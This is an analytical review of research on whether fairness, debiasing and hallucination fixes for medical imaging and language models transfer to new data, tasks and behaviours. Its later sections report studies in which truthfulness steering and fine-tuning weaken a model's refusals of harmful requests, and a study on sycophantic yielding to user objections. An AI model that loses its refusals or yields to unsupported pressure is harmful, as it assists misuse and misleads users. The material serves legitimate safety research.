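A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing the next hospital's patients. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose a model using only Boston data, after discarding models that ranked patients much worse than the best ordinary one. They measured how much larger each chosen model's fairness gap was in the new data than that of the fairest model available, and averaged this difference over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute.

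Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston worked less well than choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap relative to the fairest model. The p-values for these comparisons are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, far too small to come from 42 combinations. They must reflect the 1,000 random resamplings of those combinations, and they are little guide to the size of the advantage.

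Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, dispute the idea that a model should reveal as little as possible about the patient's group. If a model's features have the same distribution in both groups, it must flag the same share of each group as ill. When 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, the two groups' overall error rates must then add up to at least 20 percentage points. The model's error rates also can't match across the groups for both sick and healthy patients, unless its predictions are useless.

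Their experiments are consistent with this. On Dutch census data, removing nearly all information about the group raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the model's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.71. CDANN instead makes the features match separately among positives and among negatives. A method based on the same principle left a gap of 0.03 and a ranking score of 0.89. Unlike matching the features overall, this kind of matching also holds under a pure label shift.

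DANN aims for the first kind of match, so its success in the X-ray study is puzzling. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove the information they target, and they suggest that earlier benefits came from this failure. Partial removal may have acted as a mild constraint on training. But their training and test data had the same share of positives in each group, so they did not test whether complete removal would spoil DANN's advantage at other hospitals.

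Later studies have tested fewer methods, with mixed results. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) tested two fixes for racial fairness in X-ray models. FairCLIP, an older fix, improved fairness by 34% when the training and test X-rays came from the same collection, but by 14% when a model trained on X-rays from Boston was tested on X-rays from California. The paper's own method, which trains the features against an adversary, still improved fairness by 32% on the Californian X-rays. Both models were helped by further training on a tenth of the labelled Californian data.

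*FairEnc* (2026), a model for detecting glaucoma, stayed fair on a different type of eye image but did not always keep its advantage in accuracy, the reverse of the pattern in Boston. All these tests used past records, and *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* cautions that a model may behave differently in a working clinic.

### Two separate failures in the same experiment

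Yang and colleagues also found that more equal error rates often came with less equal calibration. For models trained to detect the absence of disease, they correlated each model's gap in error rates with its gap in calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies). The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined.

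This conflict arose on Boston's own patients, before the models were applied to another hospital. The fairness theorem applies to these patients because disease is more common in some groups than in others and the predictions are imperfect. The conflict would remain even if every hospital's data looked like Boston's. The theorem does not determine how much calibration must worsen for each point of fairness gained, so the correlations describe these models, not a limit on what any model could achieve. It also does not explain why the fairer models had lower average precision, a measure of accuracy, which may be a side effect of the methods.

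The loss of fairness at other hospitals has a different cause, and would disappear if the hospitals' data were alike. No theorem requires a model with equal error rates in Boston to have unequal ones in California, and in half of the combinations the correlation was at least 0.5. When fairness criteria conflict, a hospital has to decide which matters more, but to deal with this failure it needs better information about its own patients.

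### Finding out what has changed

Schrouff and colleagues recommend working out which parts of the data have changed before choosing a remedy. Their method needs a small labelled sample from the new place and a diagram of what causes what, showing, for instance, that age affects which diseases a patient has and that both affect the image. They test each part of the data separately, after adjusting for its causes. To look for a label shift, they weight the patients so that both places have the same mix of ages and sexes, then compare how often each disease occurs.

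They first applied this to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from two American states, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points. The tests found a compound shift. The Colombian patients were older, and three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex. The images also differed. For example, among older women with one common type of growth, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

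The second case shows that a fix can fail within one hospital. Schrouff and colleagues developed a model that used the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. They developed it on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 in cardiac units. Before any fix, its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones.

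They then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, but grew to 11.4 in the cardiac units. We would expect this if the adjustment favoured patients who already had an advantage there.

The tests again found a compound shift, in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues think most of these differences come from the reason for admission, which the model did not have. The fix may therefore have failed partly because the model lacked this information, though nobody tested whether adding it would have kept the fix working.

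These tests can detect a shift but can't rule one out, because a small sample may miss it. Their results also depend on the causal diagram, which researchers have to assume.

### What a guarantee of fairness requires

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive upper limits on how unfair a model can become on new data. To use them, a developer has to know how unfair the model is on its original data and an upper bound on how much each group's data could change. The general limit is the greatest unfairness that any data within those bounds could produce. This is often hard to calculate, so they derive simpler formulas for particular kinds of shift.

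Since a pure label shift leaves equal error rates intact, the formula for it concerns demographic parity, here meaning that the model flags the same share of each group. For two groups,

$$\text{new gap} \;\le\; \text{old gap} + \sum_{g} B_g\,\lvert \text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g \rvert$$

where *B*_g is the largest possible change in group *g*'s base rate, and TPR and FPR are the shares of positives and negatives that the model flags. Suppose a model flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups, and the disease becomes 20 points more common in one group. The gap can then grow by 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points.

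A more accurate model has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, so its gap can grow more. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and guaranteed fairness. But the trade-off reflects the criterion more than the model, since a good test should flag more people when more of them are ill.

Their formula for covariate shift assumes that people with the same recorded features keep the same chance of being positive. For demographic parity, each group *g* can add up to

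$$\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,V_g}$$

to the gap, where *β*_g is the share of the group that the model flags at home and *V*_g measures how unevenly the frequencies of different inputs change. If the model flags half of a group and the frequencies typically change by 20%, *V*_g is 0.04 and the group can add 10 points. If it flags only a tenth of the group, the figure is 6 points.

Chen and colleagues tested both formulas on 1.6 million American census records, using models that predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than that. Changes between 2014 and 2018 resembled a label shift, and the label-shift formula overestimated how much the gap grew but got the order of magnitude right. Differences between states resembled a covariate shift, and the covariate-shift formula was useful only for some of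 the thresholds they tried.

Neither formula covers the skin or intensive-care failures, because both failures involved compound shifts. Chen and colleagues note that a developer can't combine the two formulas without further information about how the data changed. The guarantees also require the developer to set a limit in advance on how much the data can change. A developer with enough labelled data from the new place to set that limit reliably may find it easier to test the model there directly.

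### Bias that survives in word embeddings

Fixes in language research failed in similar ways when researchers changed the measure or the task. Older language programs represent each word as a list of numbers, called a *word embedding*, and words that people use in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from their training text. One popular set completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A well-known fix finds a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she", and removes it from words that should be neutral.

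Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that much of the bias survives this fix. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 99.9% of words before the fix and 92.5% after it. Chance would give about 50%. A classifier trained on 1,000 words identified the original bias of 4,000 others with 98.3% accuracy before the fix and 88.9% after it.

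After the fix, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction hardly changes which words are near each other. The fix was a complete success by its own measure, which counted only what the fix removed. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the remaining information was available, but did not test whether any application used it.

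X-ray models have a similar weakness. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) used a method that removes the demographic information a linear classifier can detect, but more flexible classifiers still recovered some demographic information.

### Internal measures and bias in use

WEAT, the most common measure of bias in embeddings, compares how close two sets of words, such as male and female words, are to two other sets, such as words about career and family. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether lowering this score makes applications fairer, as many researchers had assumed. They used hundreds of models, some that identified which person a pronoun refers to and others that detected hate speech in English or Spanish. They made the embeddings more or less biased, then compared the WEAT score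 with the difference in the finished system's performance between groups.

They found no relationship that held across tasks and languages. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall (the share of hateful posts that the system finds) was positive when they altered finished embeddings and negative when they altered the text the embeddings were trained on.

The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings. This task matched WEAT most closely, since both rely on common occupations. But the correlation disappeared with fastText, which builds word embeddings from fragments of words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

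Evidence is mixed on how closely internal bias in newer models is linked to bias in use. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that some studies found weak links in fine-tuned models, while others found stronger links in prompted models and in summarising. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), some researchers blame the conflict on mismatched measures.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

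Developers often fine-tune one language model for many tasks, so a fix that survived fine-tuning would save a lot of work. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether debiasing survives in RoBERTa, a model from before the chatbot era. They fine-tuned it on one dataset with a debiasing method, replaced its final layer, and then fine-tuned it again, without debiasing, on another dataset.

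One of the biases was the tendency of hate speech detectors to flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they mention a group. The score in the table is the sum, over 25 group terms, of the difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. The datasets came from two internet forums, Gab and Stormfront.

| | Gab to new Gab posts | Stormfront to Gab | Gab to Stormfront |
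|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier fine-tuning | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier fine-tuning without debiasing | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier fine-tuning with debiasing | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Debiasing on the final dataset itself | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the effects of debiasing transfer, and the third row is lower than the first in every column. But much of the improvement between forums came from the earlier fine-tuning without any debiasing. Debiasing added 7.7 points when both datasets came from Gab, but only 1.8 and 1.4 points when the forum changed. Those two smaller gains are within the variation between training runs.

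Other tests give stronger evidence of transfer. On harmless newspaper sentences that mention a group, the model moved from Gab to Stormfront was 81.2% accurate with debiasing and 77.0% without it, and accuracy varied by only about a point between runs. Transfer also helped with detectors that wrongly flag posts in African American English. Debiasing on a different dataset beforehand raised accuracy on such posts from 78.8% to 81.2%, while debiasing directly on the final dataset lowered it to 77.5% at best.

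The fix worked less well when the task changed. Jin and colleagues debiased a model that predicts occupations from short biographies, then fine-tuned it for the pronoun task. Its gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, smaller than the 10.5 without debiasing but larger than the 8.0 for a model that had never learned to predict occupations. Combining fixes for three biases was also unreliable, and one version failed to learn the pronoun task properly in five of six runs.

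Freezing the debiased part of the model to preserve the fix increased the bias in two of three comparisons and made the model less accurate in all three. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model with less freedom to adapt relies on simple cues, such as the mention of a group. They also found that debiasing reduced both the model's reliance on group words and how strongly fine-tuning could alter that reliance, which may be why the fix often lasted.

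### What made transfer succeed

Similarity between the old and new settings helped in several of these experiments. Debiasing had the largest effect when both datasets came from Gab, and WEAT predicted bias best in a task built on the same occupations. But surface similarity was not enough for the general and cardiac units, which belonged to the same hospital. For a fix to transfer, the relationship it relies on has to stay the same, such as how a disease looks in each group.

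Data from the new setting can make up for differences between settings. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reduced bias in X-ray models on both the original collection of images and another one. The largest reduction came from retraining the final stage and using active learning, in which the model selects the examples people label next.

The method by An and colleagues doesn't need diagnoses for the new data, only the images and the patients' groups. A model that is already fair on the original data predicts the diagnoses for the new images, then is trained to give the same answer when a program alters an image slightly. Training puts more weight on groups for which the answers are less accurate. They prove that this limits unfairness on both the original and the new data under certain conditions. In particular, the initial model must be wrong on fewer than a third of cases in every group,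 and small alterations must link each group's original images to its new ones. In their experiments, the method improved fairness and accuracy on the new data without making the model worse on the original data.

If no data from the new setting are available, removing group information can still help, but only under some conditions. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call removal "effective" if it takes out group information that an ordinary model would have used, and "harmless" if it loses nothing useful for predicting the label. They prove that it can't be both when the training and test data have the same distribution, because a well-trained ordinary model uses group information only if it improves prediction. Effective removal can be harmless only if the information is misleading in the training data and the bias is absent from the new data.

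They also trained models on deliberately biased medical images and tested them on unbiased ones. In one version, they marked a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Removing information about the group raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group when the images clearly revealed group membership, as chest X-rays do with sex. It lowered accuracy for both groups when the images did not, as with sex in retinal photographs. This may partly explain why DANN did well on chest X-rays, and it suggests that the same method could do harm on other images. Accuracy on home data is also a poor guide to whether such a fix works, because the misleading information still improves the score there.

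## Language model fixes scored on behaviours they did not target

A fix can do harm even when the data and task stay the same. Developers usually measure the behaviour they set out to correct, so they miss side effects until someone measures other behaviours too. Researchers have now done this for several kinds of fix, and they often describe the side effects as an unavoidable trade-off, though most of their results don't support a claim that strong.

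### One stereotype targeted, four measured

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce one kind of stereotype at a time and measured all four kinds each time: gender, profession, race and religion. They tested four methods on ten open models with one to seven billion parameters, for a total of 160 runs across the four targets.

Two of the methods subtract a direction that represents the bias from the model's activations, as an older fix did with word embeddings. Logit steering does this in one layer, and activation patching does it in the last five. A third method, BiasEdit, changes a small part of the model's weights. The fourth is to prompt the model to avoid the stereotype.

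The scores come from StereoSet, a collection of short contexts with three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical continuation is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotypical one is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated one is "Dogs have funny tails". The model writes nothing itself. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the three sentences and compute two numbers. *L* is the percentage of examples in which the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the unrelated one, which is a rough measure of coherence. *S* is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, so the ideal is 50. The combined score, called ICAT, is

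$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\; 100 - S)}{50}$$

A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72. If a fix halves the bias, bringing *S* to 55, but lowers *L* to 80, the score is still 72. A lower combined score can therefore mean that the model has become less coherent, even if its stereotypes are weaker.

The combined score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of the runs. Each run also produced three scores for untargeted stereotypes, and 31.5% of these 480 scores became significantly worse.

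The first figure matters more because a trade-off requires a gain in one place to offset a loss in another, and about four runs in five produced no significant gain. Even if we ignore coherence and count any fall in *S* as a success, only 78 of the 160 runs succeeded, about as many as random changes to the models would have produced. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of its runs, the prompt in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%.

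The size of the losses also suggests general damage. Fixes aimed at race lowered the combined score for profession by an average of 3.20 points, and fixes aimed at profession lowered it by 3.16. If the methods reduced one bias at the expense of another, the profession score should have been higher when profession was the target.

Some of this weakness may come from the way Chand and colleagues applied the methods. They used the two subtraction methods at a single strength. They used BiasEdit to edit the same layer in every model, although its developers had found that some layers work better than others. Only three of the ten models are chat or instruction-tuned versions, so a request to avoid stereotypes may have had little effect on the other seven.

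StereoSet also has problems. The part used here contains 976 examples about race but only 78 about religion, so a single example moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points. Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations as an untargeted category, as we would expect from the smallest sample. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion is also more entangled with other topics, but they acknowledge that the sample is small. They cite critics who found spelling and grammar mistakes in StereoSet and "stereotypes" that harm nobody. The test only compares the probabilities of ready-made sentences, so it may be as poor a guide to a model's behaviour in use as WEAT was for word embeddings.

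The title refers to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. They proved that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that gains on some problems must lose on the rest. Chand and colleagues tested only four kinds of stereotype, and they call the theorem a "lens" without deriving anything from it. The scores are defined so that a model could reach 100 on all four. Some of their own runs reduced the targeted stereotype and the others together, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that every debiasing intervention makes something else worse.

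Related biases can apparently improve together as well as interfere with each other. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), debiasing three small, older models for gender and race also changed their scores for several other categories, including nationality, religion and physical appearance, which the paper counts as improvements. The overall share of stereotypical preferences fell from 60.5% to 51.9% in BERT, close to the ideal of 50%, and from 58.2% to 46.2% in TinyBERT, which is below the ideal.

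### Saying less and knowing better

A model describing a photograph may mention a chair that isn't there. It can avoid this mistake by recognising chairs more reliably or by mentioning fewer things, and either change improves its score on many tests.

If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with ten objects has a 40% chance of containing at least one invented object (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a caption with eight has a 34% chance. Leaving out two objects at random therefore lowers the share of faulty captions by six points, even though the model recognises objects no better and 5% of the objects it mentions are still invented.

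Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, looked for this effect in six methods that reduce hallucination without retraining. They applied the methods to three models that take images as input, each with about seven billion parameters. They ran CHAIR, a captioning test, on 500 photographs and recorded how many captions contained an invented object and *recall*, the share of the real objects that the captions mentioned. AMBER, with 1,004 images, has a similar pair of measures.

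For the model LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between errors and coverage was 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER, so when errors fell, the captions usually covered less of the picture. But each correlation rests on only seven points, one for the original model and one for each method. Seven unrelated points would give a correlation that strong, positive or negative, more than one time in twenty. Much of the pattern also comes from methods that failed to reduce errors. VCD, for example, raised the share of faulty captions from 33.0% to 42.6% and recall from 64.7% to 69.9%.

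The table gives the CHAIR results for the three methods that did most to reduce errors across the models, all in per cent except for length:

| | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Recall | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.0 | 9.1 | 64.7 | 173 |
| with CAAC | 30.0 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 152 |
| with CEI | 30.6 | 9.8 | 64.5 | 140 |
| with AFTER | 25.8 | 9.3 | 62.9 | 216 |
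| InstructBLIP | 50.8 | 15.9 | 75.7 | 102 |
| with CAAC | 38.6 | 11.6 | 72.8 | 94 |
| with CEI | 30.4 | 8.0 | 69.2 | 103 |
| with AFTER | 30.6 | 7.6 | 69.4 | 98 |

Fazli and colleagues' own methods, CAAC and CEI, kept recall almost unchanged on LLaVA-NeXT, which would not happen under a strict trade-off. But the gains were small. CAAC's three points amount to 15 captions out of 500, and CEI slightly increased the share of mentioned objects that were invented. Both methods lowered recall on InstructBLIP, and CEI lowered it by 11 points on LLaVA-1.5, the third model.

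Errors and coverage tend to move together in these data, but not always. AMBER provides a better counterexample, which the paper does not discuss. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC reduced the hallucination rate from 31.3% to 23.0%, while coverage fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%. AFTER improved both measures on the same model, but it includes a component trained on AMBER, so this was not an independent test. Some methods made both measures worse. With M3ID, 69.8% of InstructBLIP's captions contained an invented object, up from 50.8%, and recall fell slightly.

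Lower recall also doesn't prove that a method only makes a model mention fewer objects. Dropping objects from InstructBLIP's captions at random would have left the share of invented objects among those mentioned at 15.9%, but AFTER lowered it to 7.6%. Assuming that correct mentions fell in line with recall, AFTER removed roughly 60% of the invented objects and about 8% of the real ones. Removing the objects that the original model was least confident about might work as well, but nobody has tried this and compared the two at equal recall, so AFTER could be another Fix A.

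Caption length is a poor sign of a model's caution. AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions by 25%, yet they mentioned fewer real objects, while CEI shortened them by 19% with hardly any drop in the real objects mentioned.

Fazli and colleagues also tested the models on MMStar, 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, covering perception, reasoning, science and mathematics. They argue that a method that really improved a model's understanding of images should at least not lower its score on this benchmark. No method raised the overall score on more than one of the three models. Only two of 18 combinations of method and model gained more than a point in fine-grained perception. AGLA, an attention-based method, raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points but lowered its science score by 10.4.

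But MMStar was very hard for these models. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The original models scored between 32% and 34% overall, and one of them, LLaVA-NeXT, scored below chance on science, at 17.6%. With 250 questions per subject, changes of a few points may be little more than different guesses. AGLA also sampled words with some randomness, whereas the original models always used the most probable word. The results undermine the claim that fewer invented objects means better vision, but they are weaker evidence that the methods damage vision.

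Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, traced how one method, VTI, shortens captions. VTI steers a model with a direction derived from intact and damaged images. The researchers held the caption text fixed and measured the probabilities at each step. VTI narrowed the gap between the most likely next word and the marker that ends the text, so captions stopped sooner. The direction meant to represent hallucination also contained something like a tendency to keep writing.

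Their own method, MESA, looks for a cleaner direction. It trains a small network to disturb the model's representation of the image in a way that provokes hallucination, with a penalty for changing the probabilities of other words. The resulting shift in activations supplies the steering vector. On CHAIR with LLaVA-1.5:

| | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Recall | Length (tokens) |
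|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

MESA does better than VTI on every measure, which means much of the harm VTI caused was avoidable. With Qwen-VL, MESA cut the share of faulty captions from 38.7% to 29.0% and left recall unchanged at 72.7%. These figures somewhat overstate MESA's benefits, because the researchers set its strength after looking at results on CHAIR. When LLaVA-1.5 chose words with some randomness, MESA lowered recall by 0.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the sampling rule, compared with 1.9 points in the table.

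Some trade-off between errors and omissions may remain whatever the method. If a blurred shape could be a chair or a box, and nothing else in the image shows which, a model must either risk an error or leave the object out. A steering vector cannot supply the missing information.

### Four kinds of error and three interventions

Captioning tests measure one kind of error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a benchmark of 9,448 items to separate four:

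- A knowledge error occurs when the model has stored something false or outdated.
- Missing knowledge is tested with questions about recent news, private matters and invented entities, which the model has no way of knowing about.
- A reasoning error occurs when the model has the facts but combines them wrongly.
- An instruction error breaks an explicit requirement, such as a word limit or a file format.

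The paper calls all four hallucination, although an answer of the wrong length need not contain anything false. Its main use here is an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, switched to the instruction-tuned version of the model, or fine-tuned the model on reasoning through grade-school mathematics problems. The table gives error rates in per cent, and the tuned versions had one example in the prompt like the original:

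| | Original, one example | No examples | Three examples | Instruction-tuned | Tuned on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | 43.2 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Instruction errors | 35.3 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning errors | 95.0 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the interventions form a "tradeoff structure", but only tuning on mathematics (the last column) fits that description. It reduced mathematical errors by 5.9 points and raised the other three error rates by between 17.6 and 26.6 points. Using three examples instead of one lowered all four error rates very slightly. Instruction tuning reduced knowledge errors by 4.5 points and instruction errors by 1.5, while mathematical errors rose by only 0.2 points from a rate that was already about 95%.

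The large losses in the last column have a simpler explanation than a conflict between reasoning and knowledge. Networks trained on one narrow task tend to lose skills that the new training doesn't exercise, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. A model that has just learned to answer everything like a school mathematics problem may ignore a required format or confidently answer a question about an invented person. Researchers could test this explanation by tuning the model on the same mathematics problems mixed with other material, or on an equally narrow set that involves no reasoning. If mixing removed the losses, or the other narrow set produced them too, reasoning would not be the cause.

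A model can reason well and also have low rates of the other errors. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate of the 24 models in the benchmark, with rates of 13.8% for knowledge errors, 6.4% for missing knowledge, 15.8% for instruction errors and 19.7% for reasoning errors. But it differs from an 8B model in almost every respect, so its results don't show that the small model could do as well.

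### When more truthful answers come with fewer refusals

More worryingly, a fix for truthfulness can make a model less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested two published methods that alter a model's activations to make it more truthful. They applied them to Llama 3 8B and scored it on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and on two sets of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Both methods made the model more truthful but also made it refuse harmful requests less often.

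The researchers then built their own steering direction by training a very small add-on to the model on false answers and steering the opposite way. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 14.4% to as much as 26.1%. The model refused slightly less often under mild steering, but far less often at the strengths that improved truthfulness most.

To find out why, they examined the model's *attention heads*, small parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. They switched off one head at a time and recorded how far this lowered the log-probability of a wrong answer and of the right one. For each head, they computed

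$$C = I_{\text{wrong}} - I_{\text{right}}$$

where the two terms are those reductions. A positive *C* means that the head favours the wrong answer. The same procedure with refusals and harmful replies identified heads that favour refusing. Some heads appeared in both groups. Steering towards truthfulness dampened them, which would explain why refusals weakened too. When Mahmoud and colleagues interfered with the shared heads alone, refusals also weakened, so these heads do contribute to refusing.

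Alternatively, refusal may be easy to disturb, so that almost any strong change to the model weakens it. The paper provides some support for this, because fine-tuning on harmless commonsense questions also weakened refusals. Comparing the truthfulness methods with random changes of the same size would help distinguish the two explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the gain was truthfulness and how much was willingness to answer. The paper illustrates a "truthful response" with a reply to a question about race and crime. The reply gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI, but the model almost certainly made them up, since all six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9.

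### How shared components cause side effects

In a transformer, the same neurons and attention heads contribute to many behaviours, and one pattern of activity can carry several meanings. If a developer weakens a component because it contributes to a fault, everything else that relies on that component changes too.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) examined whether training a model not to abandon correct answers when a user merely objects also affects how it responds to evidence that an answer is wrong. The training often made models less likely to correct their mistakes when given such evidence. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 percentage points less often after training, but it also accepted good evidence about 50 points less often.

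In each of four models, the researchers listed the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on TruthfulQA. The two lists had 32 to 45 neurons in common. They also computed the average shift in activations that each kind of message caused. The cosine between the two shifts, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was around 0.6.

With a cosine of 0.6, pushing the activations ten units against giving in also pushes them six units against accepting evidence. A developer can remove this overlap by subtracting from the first direction the part that lies along the second. The remainder is *orthogonal* (at right angles) to the second direction and, after rescaling, keeps 80% of the original effect on the first, since √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If behaviour depended on these two directions alone, a developer could separate them with little loss of effect. Separation would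 become impossible only as the cosine approached 1, which it did in some middle layers of one model, Gemma 3.

Results are weaker in real models. Ma and colleagues counted a steering setting as selective if the model gave in no more often than before and accepted evidence more often, whether the evidence came as a neutral note or as the user's own claim. Making the directions orthogonal raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36, but in Llama 3.1 the number fell from two to one.

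The measured overlap may also exaggerate how much the two behaviours share. Both shifts were measured from a conversation with no second message, so each includes whatever happens inside the model when any further message arrives. This common part makes the directions look more alike. A conversation with a neutral second message would have been a better baseline.

Training can improve two behaviours even when they overlap. The cosine was positive for every combination of model and dataset, yet training on both behaviours together improved both in nine of the 16 combinations. On a set of questions about obscure people and works, Llama 3.1 trained only to resist pressure gave in 41.9 points less often and accepted evidence about ten points more often. A shared component makes a side effect possible, but whether it occurs, and in which direction, depends partly on the training data and the task.

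*SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how steering affected a range of behaviours and similarly found that the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target. Steering against bias, for instance, changed hallucination rates unpredictably in two models, while reasoning mostly stayed intact.

### What a successful separation proves

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to protect refusals by separating them from the other contents of the shared heads. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature has one meaning. They picked out features connected with refusing and discarded those that also tracked wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions while blocking any change along the protected features. If *g* is the change that training would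 normally make at some step, the model receives

$$g' = g - \Pi(g)$$

where Π(*g*) is the part of *g* that lies along those features. Training can still change everything else.

| Llama 3 8B | Commonsense accuracy | Harmful requests answered | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.8% | 0.8% | 34.8% |
| Ordinary light fine-tuning | 80.8% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| With refusal features protected | 82.7% | 0.6% | 36.5% |

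The model learned the task, kept its refusals and became slightly more truthful. The protection lowered its average score across seven tasks, including the commonsense questions, by 1.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference in refusals was also small, about a dozen requests out of 500.

In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the harmless training data with a mixture that included harmful instructions and replies. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered more than half of the harmful requests in one of the two sets. With the selected features protected, it answered 4%. When 100 randomly chosen features in each layer were protected instead, the figure was still 40%, which suggests that the choice of features mattered and that restricting the training was not enough. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that entangled components cause the loss of refusals,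 because separating them prevents most of the loss.

But Mahmoud and colleagues never applied the protection to the methods that prompted the experiment, which were the two truthfulness methods and their own steering direction. Nobody yet knows whether these methods could keep their full gains in truthfulness without reducing refusals.

Even a partial separation refutes the claim that no model can become more truthful without refusing less, and the last row of the table is a counterexample. The row doesn't show that every gain in truthfulness can avoid this side effect, or that one model can avoid all side effects at once. A failed separation would have shown even less, because the next method might succeed, as MESA did where VTI had failed.

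The fairness theorem concerns conflicting demands on the same output, which no change to a model's internals can reconcile. Truthfulness and refusal do not conflict in this way. A model can satisfy both by correcting a misconception about vaccines in one conversation and declining to help with a crime in another. When a single request calls for both, the model can refuse without saying anything false.

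## Language model fixes tested on new prompts, tasks and cues

A fix is of little use if it works only on the prompts its developer tuned it with, even if it has no side effects. Transfer is easy to test with steering vectors, because a researcher can build a vector on one task and apply it unchanged to another. Using more varied examples to build or train a fix has improved transfer in some experiments and made no difference in others, depending on why the fix failed.

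### How to build and apply a steering vector

Suppose a developer wants a model to write more formally. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for this and other writing styles, 36 in all, in five steps:

1. A capable model writes instructions that ask for formal writing and others that forbid it. It also writes everyday questions, such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?"
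2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that don't follow the instruction.
3. At one layer of the steered model, they record the activations for every token (a word or part of a word) in the answers. Each token has a list of a few thousand numbers. They average these lists over the formal answers and, separately, over the informal ones.
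4. Subtracting the informal average from the formal one gives the steering vector *v*.
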